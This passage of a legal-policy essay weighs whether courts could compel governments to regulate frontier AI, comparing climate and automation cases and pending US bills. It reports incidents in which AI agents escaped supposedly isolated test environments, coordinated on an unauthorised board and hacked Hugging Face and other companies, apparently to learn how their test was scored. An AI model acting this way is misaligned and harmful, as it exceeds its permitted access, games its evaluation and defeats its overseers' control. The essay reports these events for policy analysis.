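At least some scenarios in which humans lose control of AI now have some basis in reality. In 2024, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that opposed California's earlier bill, could still tell legislators that the bill dealt with "nightmare scenarios for which there is no basis in reality".

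In July 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that Anthropic's agents had also reached the internet from a supposedly secure internal environment and hacked into companies.

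California sued OpenAI in November over 80 loss-of-control incidents, including the Hugging Face attack, according to *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026). The state has yet to prove its allegations, but courts can handle this type of dispute. They can read the agents' logs, question engineers and order the company to produce internal documents. They can establish how the agents got out much as they establish how a factory fire started. The evidence could also help someone who later sues a government, because outsiders otherwise depend on what companies choose to disclose.

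A claim about extinction also requires that AI systems pursue aims that conflict with human survival, gain the means to kill people on a huge scale and defeat every attempt to stop them. The July attack is evidence that agents can escape isolation and work together in ways their developer did not intend, but it is much weaker evidence for these further steps. METR thought the agents' main motive was to learn how the test was scored, and people detected and investigated what they had done.

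In climate cases, scientists have traced the causal chain as far as the victims. Researchers have attributed about 31% of Switzerland's heat-related deaths between 1991 and 2018 to human-caused climate change. Nobody can make a similar calculation for a catastrophe that has not happened. Druzin and colleagues answer that people may get only one chance with AI, since nobody could correct the mistake after losing control of a hostile and much more capable system. If they are right, waiting for evidence of the final step would be absurd. But their claim would also be impossible to test against experience, so a court would have to rely on whichever theory it found more convincing.

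The Swiss judgment suggests how the European Court of Human Rights might treat the two kinds of harm. The Court said, when deciding whether the association should have had access to a Swiss court, that future harm need not be imminent if it is "real and highly probable (or virtually certain)" unless someone acts. More break-ins by AI agents could well meet that test, but extinction could not while expert estimates differ so much. The judges also wrote that a state's duty to protect people depends on evidence of a risk above a certain threshold (§ 438).

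The German rule from the CERN case, that the graver the harm, the less likely it needs to be, would favour a claimant more. A claimant who cited the UN panel and the July attack would also have far stronger scientific support than the woman who brought that case, although the court would probably still let the government choose between competing experts.

A claimant would therefore do better to start with a more immediate danger, such as AI agents disabling a hospital's computers. Human rights law protects people rather than software companies, so an attack on Hugging Face alone would probably not be enough, but an attack on a hospital obviously threatens lives. The claimant might also lose little by making the narrower argument, because stronger isolation, independent testing and compulsory incident reporting would help prevent attacks on hospitals and also reduce the risk of a larger loss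 of control.

### A few developers in a few countries

A court can in some ways choose a remedy more easily for AI than for climate change. Greenhouse gases come from millions of cars, boilers and farms, so a government that has to cut them must change how most of the population lives. Only a few companies train frontier models, and they need huge data centres to do it. A company can also postpone training a model, which no government could do with its country's emissions. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge*, reported on 1 December that Anthropic had postponed training its next frontier model by six weeks, to January.

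This also helps with causation. Switzerland produced a tiny share of global emissions, and the Strasbourg judges had to explain why its inaction still mattered. If the United States failed to control a company that did a large share of the world's frontier AI development, a judge could much more easily find that regulation would have had a "real prospect" of reducing the danger.

Most other states have less control over the source of the risk than Switzerland had. Every country emits greenhouse gases and can emit less, but a country with no frontier developer has no training runs to restrict. It can control how people use AI within its borders, and a large market can also apply its rules to any company that offers a model there, as the European Union does. A small country acting alone has little influence over what an American or Chinese company trains, so a claim against it would have to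 concern protection at home, such as the security of its hospitals and power stations.

Even a state with many developers might achieve less than expected by restricting training, because some of the work may move abroad. The Norwegian courts faced a similar uncertainty about whether other countries would replace Norway's oil. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose would need to include both the United States and China to be effective, and no national court can order both countries to join.

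### Two possible orders

Suppose that a court in a country with several frontier developers accepts that the right to life requires some protection from AI. It could make either of these orders:

- *The cap.* The state must prevent any training run above 10²⁷ operations on its territory until it has a licensing system.
- *The assessment.* Within 12 months, the state must publish an assessment of the danger that frontier AI poses to life, covering known incidents, existing safeguards and the main disagreements among experts. Within six more months, it must decide whether to regulate further and publish its reasons.

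| Objection to the court's competence | The cap | The assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Judges lack expertise | Serious: they must choose the number | Moderate: they must check what the document covers |
| The problem is polycentric | Serious: many people who would bear the effects are not in court | Slight: the government can consult them before it decides |
| Judges see one hazard at a time | Serious: they cannot weigh the benefits of new models against the danger | Slight: it takes up officials' time, but they still set the priorities |
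| Judges should defer on predictions at the frontiers of science | Serious: they replace the government's prediction with their own | Slight: the government makes the prediction and explains it |
| Court proceedings are slow | Serious: the number soon goes out of date | Moderate: the assessment goes out of date too, but officials can revise it |
| Judges cannot supervise the remedy | Slight to moderate: there are few large training runs to check | Slight: there are two documents and two deadlines |

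The main difficulty with the cap is justifying the number. A government lawyer would ask why the court chose 10²⁷ and not 10²⁶ or 10²⁸. The Dutch judges could answer a similar question by citing the IPCC's range, but here the court would have no such range and no scientific finding that the danger begins at any of the three numbers.

The cap could also miss the danger that persuaded the court to act. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were already trained. They were dangerous in July because many were running at once, they could reach one another and their isolation failed. A limit on the next training run would not have changed any of these conditions.

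Its effects would reach far beyond the developers. Hospitals and researchers might lose the benefits of a better model, chip manufacturers might lose orders, and the armed forces might worry about falling behind a rival. The judges would hear little from most of these groups. Fuller's railway crossing example applies here too, because a court that prevents one kind of accident may cause others it cannot see.

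The cap would be fairly easy to supervise, whereas the American judges in *Juliana* thought a climate order would fail on that point. Officials would have to watch only a few companies and some very large data centres, although they would also need rules to stop a developer from splitting one training run into several or doing more of the work after the main run.

A court could best justify a halt as a temporary measure. A judge who suspended large training runs for three months while officials examined the danger would be acting on the ground that it had not been assessed, and would not have to decide that 10²⁷ operations is the right limit. The American court in the frost-bacteria case did something similar, but it was enforcing a statute against an agency that had approved the experiment. A judge who halted training runs that need no approval would have to create the restriction.

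The assessment avoids most of these problems because the judges do not have to know whether AI could cause extinction. They can check whether it deals with the July attack, explains what would happen if agents escaped again, and takes account of the UN panel's warning. If the government concludes that the evidence is still too weak for new laws, the court can accept that conclusion as long as the government's reasons address the main evidence against it. This is close to what the US Supreme Court required of the Environmental Protection Agency in 2007.

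The order would still be a significant intrusion. Hiscott and colleagues reported in August that the White House had announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI capabilities but was not publishing it. An order to publish would force a government in that position to show its method or justify keeping it secret. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model helps hackers could itself help them. Judges could let officials keep such details in a confidential annex, as they already do with some security evidence, but would then have to decide which claims of secrecy were genuine.

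Getting the information may be harder than writing the report. In climate cases, the government usually holds the relevant figures, and the European Court of Human Rights can relax its normal standard of proof when only the government has the evidence (§ 427). With frontier AI, the companies know most about what their models can do, so a government could not produce a serious assessment without making them disclose test results and incidents. In some countries that might require a new law, so even this modest order could require parliament to act.

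Judges would also have to decide how good the assessment must be, the question that divided the Norwegian Supreme Court. They could reasonably reject a report that left out incidents inside AI companies, because those incidents are the best evidence available. They would find it harder to justify demanding a numerical probability of extinction, because experts have no agreed way to calculate one and a government forced to give a figure would have to make it more precise than the evidence supports.

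The assessment's main weakness is that it protects nobody directly. The order allows 18 months, during which developers may release several generations of models. The UN panel's warning about late evidence is a serious objection, because an honest government might report that the evidence is unclear and then wait until it is too late. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely and near has good reason to prefer the cap, despite its faults.

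The assessment could still make a later case easier to judge. If the government concluded that the danger was grave and then did nothing, a claimant could return to court with an official finding of fact. If the government had also named a level of risk it considered unacceptable, judges would have something like the outside standard that climate courts relied on and would not have to invent one.

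## Speed and democratic choice in AI regulation

Judge Eicke warned that by the time the European Court of Human Rights rules on a law, the state has often replaced it (§ 15). With AI, the technology may also have changed by then.

### AI during the Swiss climate case

| Date | Swiss climate case | AI at the time |
|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | The women ask the government to act | DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best Go players in March |
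| November 2018 | The Federal Administrative Court dismisses their appeal | OpenAI had published its first GPT language model in June |
| May 2020 | The Federal Supreme Court rejects the case | OpenAI announced GPT-3 later that month |
| March 2023 | Strasbourg holds its hearing | OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier |
| April 2024 | Strasbourg gives judgment | Chatbots that could write essays and short programs were in wide use |
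| December 2026 | The Committee of Ministers keeps the case open | AI agents had broken into Hugging Face in July |

OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 3 × 10²³ operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵, more than 60 times as many. That increase took less than three years, roughly the time between the last Swiss ruling and the Strasbourg hearing.

Delay also hurt the applicants in the climate case. The judgment records that Ruth Schaub, one of the four women who applied with the association, was born in 1931 and died before the Court ruled. The women had asked for a 25% cut in emissions by 2020, but only five weeks of that year remained when they applied to Strasbourg. They had also asked for a 50% cut by 2030, and that demand still made sense in 2024 because a tonne of carbon dioxide still had the same effect on the climate.

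Suppose someone had asked the Swiss government in November 2016 to regulate AI, and the case had taken just as long. A judge who wrote rules for the systems of 2016 would have covered image recognition and game-playing programs but hardly addressed chatbots. But an order to assess the dangers of AI every year and publish the results would still have been useful in 2024.

The dangers were easier to foresee than the technology. In June 2016 six researchers, three of them at Google, published a list of five safety problems. One was that a system might score well without doing the task its designers intended. Ten years later, METR concluded that the agents in the Hugging Face attack were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored.

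The slowness of courts is a strong reason for them not to issue detailed technical orders, but a weaker reason not to impose general duties. However, a government can meet a general duty with very little effort.

### Keeping rules up to date

A court can try to deal with this by requiring the state to revise its rules as the facts change. In the Swiss case, the Committee of Ministers stressed the need to update climate measures "as necessary", according to the Council of Europe's *H46-37 Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2025). For similar reasons, the German judges in *Kalkar* had approved of a nuclear law that tied safety to current science.

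Someone still has to notice when the government falls behind, and a claimant who has to bring a new case each time may wait years for each ruling. Indian judges sometimes avoid this by keeping a case open and issuing further orders as events unfold, which they call continuing mandamus. This is quicker, but it requires the kind of long supervision that the *Juliana* majority thought judges should not take on.

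Legislatures can be slow too. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it became law in August 2024. The original proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, so lawmakers added them during the negotiations. They could do this because a bill can change until the final vote, whereas a court normally decides the dispute the parties brought to it.

### Halting development before a final ruling

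If a mistake with AI could be irreversible, waiting for a final judgment may be the most dangerous choice. Courts can issue interim orders, which preserve the status quo until they decide the case.

Richard Posner, the judge who calculated the expected cost of the Long Island collider, set out a formula for such orders in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). A judge should grant the order if

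P × Hₚ > (1 − P) × H_d.

Here P is the probability that the claimant will win at trial, Hₚ is the harm the claimant will suffer without the order, and H_d is the harm the order will do to the defendant.

Suppose that a three-month halt to large training runs would cost developers $10 billion, and that the claimant has a 10% chance of winning. The right-hand side is then $9 billion, so the judge should order the halt only if it would prevent more than $90 billion of expected harm. If human extinction counts as a loss of $500 trillion, the result depends on how likely the halt is to prevent it:

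- At one chance in 10,000, the expected harm is $50 billion, so the judge should refuse.
- At one chance in 1,000, it is $500 billion, so the judge should order the halt.

Nobody can measure that probability well enough to choose between the two. The halt also has to prevent the disaster, because delaying the disaster by three months would be worth much less. An order to halt therefore makes more sense if somebody will use the time to test a model or repair its isolation.

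American courts would probably not reach this calculation. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a claimant must show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible. Further break-ins by AI agents might meet this test, but a small chance of extinction would not. The Strasbourg Court grants interim measures only against an imminent risk of irreparable harm, which raises the same difficulty as its test in the nuclear cases.

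The argument from irreversibility is still a good reason to prefer a short pause to none when the evidence of danger is serious. A judge can lift a pause that proves unnecessary, but the harm from failing to order a necessary one may be impossible to undo. The argument is much weaker for a long halt, which can also do permanent harm. Patients may die waiting for a treatment that a better model would have helped to find, and a rival country may gain a lead that it never loses.

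The argument also does not show that a judge should be the one to order the pause. An official with inspectors inside the companies could act faster and with better information. The case for a court stepping in is stronger if nobody else has the power to stop a dangerous training run.

### How fast a court can go

The European Court of Human Rights gave *Duarte Agostinho* priority but took three years and seven months to decide that it could not hear the case. American courts moved much faster when TikTok challenged a law that required its Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban in the United States. The company sued in May 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025, two days before the ban was due to begin.

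Congress had made that speed possible by sending all challenges straight to a federal appeals court. The judges also had a written record that the government had assembled before the case began, so they did not need a trial. Someone who sues over a danger the government has never studied has no such record, so the court would have to spend time gathering evidence or rule without it.

A court could still quickly decide a narrow question, such as whether the government has assessed the danger at all. A judge could probably answer that within weeks, because it depends only on whether an assessment exists.

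### AI laws in December 2026

The objection from democratic legitimacy is stronger when elected politicians are working on the problem. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate committee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable AI models. Three and a half years later, Congress has not passed such a law, but it has three major proposals before it. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

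| Proposal | Who would test the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The regulator could limit how fast AI capabilities grow, and developers would be liable for some harm their models do |

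The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. A legislature can therefore write into law the same delay that critics expect from a court.

Congress has moved quickly at times. The original FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it in July. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

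Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original FRONTIER Act, has not formally joined the revised version. This looks more like disagreement than neglect. The parties also disagreed during the year about whether a federal law should override state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called an earlier draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought that, as written, it would do more harm than good by overriding so many state laws. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

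The federal government also makes AI policy without Congress. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as in effect writing the Trump administration's current practice into law. They also report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Such policies protect people while they last, but a president can drop them without a vote in Congress.

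The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as in hiring, were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by safety rules. A European claimant could complain about the delay, but would struggle to argue that politicians had ignored AI.

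The case for judicial restraint is therefore strong in Europe and fairly strong in the United States for now. American voters elected a new Congress in November 2026, and it should have a chance to act. If it also ends its two-year term without passing a law, the existence of several bills will be a much weaker defence. In any case, American courts cannot order Congress to legislate, so a claimant would have to rely on duties that existing laws give federal agencies.

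### What voters can and cannot see

People whose hospital or bank might be attacked by AI agents can vote, unlike the future generations in the climate cases, so Ely's argument for judicial review is much weaker for near-term harm from AI. But three things may still distort the political choice.

AI companies can want regulation and still lobby for the kind that suits them. Many AI executives speak openly about the danger. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). In early December 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for standards that would keep people in control. In October, however, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines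 its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make the release of a dangerous model harder to stop.

Lobbying is a poor reason for a judge to set AI policy. Companies lobby on almost everything. Legislators can reject their requests, and can also compare Anthropic's draft with three stronger proposals.

Secrecy is a more serious problem. In September 2026 a coalition of campaign groups told the Senate that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight" into what the most advanced models can do. The letter, which ARI (2026) published, added that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. The groups were campaigning for stricter rules, but their complaint is fair, because voters cannot sensibly accept or reject a risk when only a company has the evidence about it.

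A court order to collect and publish information about serious incidents would reduce secrecy. It is one of the few ways a judge could improve the democratic process on AI without guessing what a better process would have decided.

Rivalry between states is the hardest of the three for a court to correct. President Trump favours rapid development partly to stay ahead of China. The American and Chinese governments might both prefer a joint slowdown to a race, but each may refuse to slow down alone. A judge in one country can bind only that country's government, so an order to slow down could help the other country get ahead without ending the race.

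### National security

Governments increasingly treat advanced AI as a national security issue. The White House put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of its new Super Intelligence Force, according to Hashim and Irwin's *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (2026). Judges tend to defer more on national security than on most other issues.

In *Winter*, environmental groups sued to protect whales from the sonar that the US Navy used in training off California. Lower courts ordered the Navy to switch off the sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards. The Supreme Court lifted that restriction, although the Navy had not completed a full study of the environmental effects. The Court relied on senior officers' sworn statements that sailors needed realistic practice in finding submarines, and held that this need outweighed any harm to the whales.

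In the TikTok case, the justices let Congress act on the government's judgement that China might use the app to collect data on Americans, without requiring proof that it had done so. Judges who apply the same deference to AI would probably uphold strict rules, but they would also hesitate to second-guess a government that rejected such rules because it thought they would help China.

Courts have less reason to defer to the government when it has not made a judgement. The Navy had explained what the restrictions would do to its training, and a court could ask for a similar explanation about AI. A responsible official could state on oath that the government had examined the risk from AI agents and explain why it had decided against new rules. If no official could do so, the court would have no judgement to defer to.

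The European Court of Human Rights has also limited this argument. In *Chahal v. the United Kingdom* (1996), Britain wanted to deport a Sikh activist to India on security grounds. The Court held that a government cannot escape effective control by the courts just by saying that national security is at stake, and noted that judges can examine secret evidence without making it public. The ruling supports requiring a government to explain its AI policy, but it does not mean that judges know better than the government how a restriction would affect a military rival.

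### Suing the companies instead

Most of the prominent American lawsuits over advanced AI are against companies. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, ABC News reports. They argue that the companies are breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of their property, such as computer systems.

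California's lawsuit against OpenAI, from the same month, concerns incidents that have already happened. Neither case asks a court to find that a government has done too little. The government is the plaintiff in California's case, which is evidence that existing law gives officials at least some power over AI companies.

Suing a company avoids the objection that judges are giving orders to elected politicians, but not the objection from competence. A court order banning new models from five companies would affect hospitals, researchers and the armed forces just as much as if the court had ordered the government to impose a cap. The nonprofits can point to a law that the legislature passed, but it bans unfair business practices in very general terms and does not specify how capable an AI model may be.

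Legislation can affect such suits, as a climate case shows. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), several states asked federal judges to limit power companies' emissions under the judge-made law of nuisance. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because Congress had given the task to the Environmental Protection Agency, which the Court considered better equipped than judges to set limits. The Court left open whether the states could rely on state law instead.

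If Congress created an AI regulator, federal courts would probably respond similarly to claims under federal judge-made law. But the nonprofits rely on state law, and none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, so passing one might not end their case. Judges would still have a new reason to refuse a general ban, because an expert body could then decide which models to stop.

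### Brazil's missing law on automation

Brazil's Supreme Court has ruled on a legislature's failure to deal with technological change. The 1988 constitution gives workers a right to "protection in the face of automation, as provided by law", but Congress never passed the law. In July 2022 the Prosecutor General asked the court to declare this omission unconstitutional. The judges unanimously agreed on 9 October 2025 and gave Congress 24 months to correct the omission (Supremo Tribunal Federal, *Ação Direta de Inconstitucionalidade por Omissão 73*, 2025).

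Both houses of Congress had denied being inactive. The Senate pointed to several bills and said that automation was hard to regulate because it affects so many occupations and technology changes so fast. The Chamber of Deputies listed fifteen bills, the oldest from 1988. The Prosecutor General answered that a legislature can fail by never finishing its deliberations as well as by never starting them. During the hearing, Justice Cármen Lúcia reminded Luís Roberto Barroso, who wrote the lead opinion, that they had debated the same clause at an event in 1993 or 1994.

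This history suggests that pending bills are weak evidence that a legislature is doing its job. But the leading AI proposals in Washington are only months old, so a court could reasonably give Congress time to consider them, though it could not reasonably wait 37 years.

Brazil's Supremo Tribunal Federal set a deadline even though the government's lawyer objected that doing so would violate the separation of powers. In a similar case in 2024, about extra pay for arduous work, the court had described its 18-month deadline as a reasonable guide for Congress and said that it was not imposing a time limit (*ADO 74* (2024)). But the court has also gone beyond guidance. In 2019, when Congress had failed to make homophobia a crime, the judges extended the existing law on racism to cover it until Congress acted.

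The automation ruling also shows that a general duty can survive technological change. The Prosecutor General filed the case four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and relied on a 2017 study of jobs. By the time of the ruling, Barroso was discussing AI that writes poetry. A clause that listed the industrial robots of 1988 would have been much less useful by then. The court acknowledged that the pace of change could make the general clause look obsolete, but held that it remained in force and still required Congress to act.

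The ruling gives little support for restricting AI development. It concerns jobs, not catastrophic accidents, and the court said that protecting workers cannot mean limiting technological progress. The court suggested training and a stronger social safety net instead. Congress has until about October 2027 to pass a law, more than five years after the Prosecutor General filed the case, so it is not yet known whether the ruling will lead to one.

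In India, anyone can bring a public-interest petition on behalf of people whose rights are at risk. In 2023 Chaitanya Rohilla, a lawyer, asked the Delhi High Court to make the government regulate deepfakes, which are realistic fake images and recordings made with AI. In November 2024 the judges told a government committee to consider the petitioners' suggestions, look at foreign rules such as the European Union's, and report within three months. They did not write any rules themselves. The government adopted rules on labelling AI-generated content in February 2026, though it had reasons besides the case, including public concern about deepfakes.

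### Giving judges permission

Unlike the Strasbourg judges, Brazil's Supreme Court works under a constitution that explicitly allows it to review legislative omissions and names automation as something the law must address. Barroso wrote that the drafters created this review because the authorities had a long history of not keeping constitutional promises (the Supremo Tribunal Federal's *ADO 73*). Critics can still argue that the court chose the wrong deadline, but they can hardly accuse it of inventing its power to review legislative inaction.

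An ordinary American statute tells courts to compel action that a government agency has unreasonably delayed. In 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency agreed to reconsider its limits on lead in household dust, which can damage children's brains. It had still not proposed new limits by December 2017, when a federal appeals court gave it 90 days to propose a rule and a year after that to finish it. The court set these deadlines without saying how much lead was safe.

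A legislature could use the same method for AI. A statute might, for example:

- require an agency to publish an assessment of frontier AI every six months, covering serious incidents at the companies;
- require the agency to decide after each assessment whether to change its rules, and to give reasons;
- allow people at risk from AI to sue if the agency misses a deadline or ignores important evidence;
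- require the court to rule within 60 days, and let it send the decision back but not rewrite it.

A statute that set deadlines for assessments and let judges enforce them would remove most of the objection from democratic legitimacy, because elected politicians would have given judges this role and could later change their minds. The deadlines would also reduce delay. Judges would still have to decide whether an assessment was good enough, but the statute could specify what it must contain, so they would not have to derive that from a right to life or to private life.

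The weakness of this solution is that it depends on the legislature. A parliament willing to let people sue over its government's inaction on AI probably already takes the danger seriously, while one uninterested in the subject will not pass such a statute. Without a statute, claimants have to rely on constitutional or human rights, and the objection from democratic legitimacy largely applies again.
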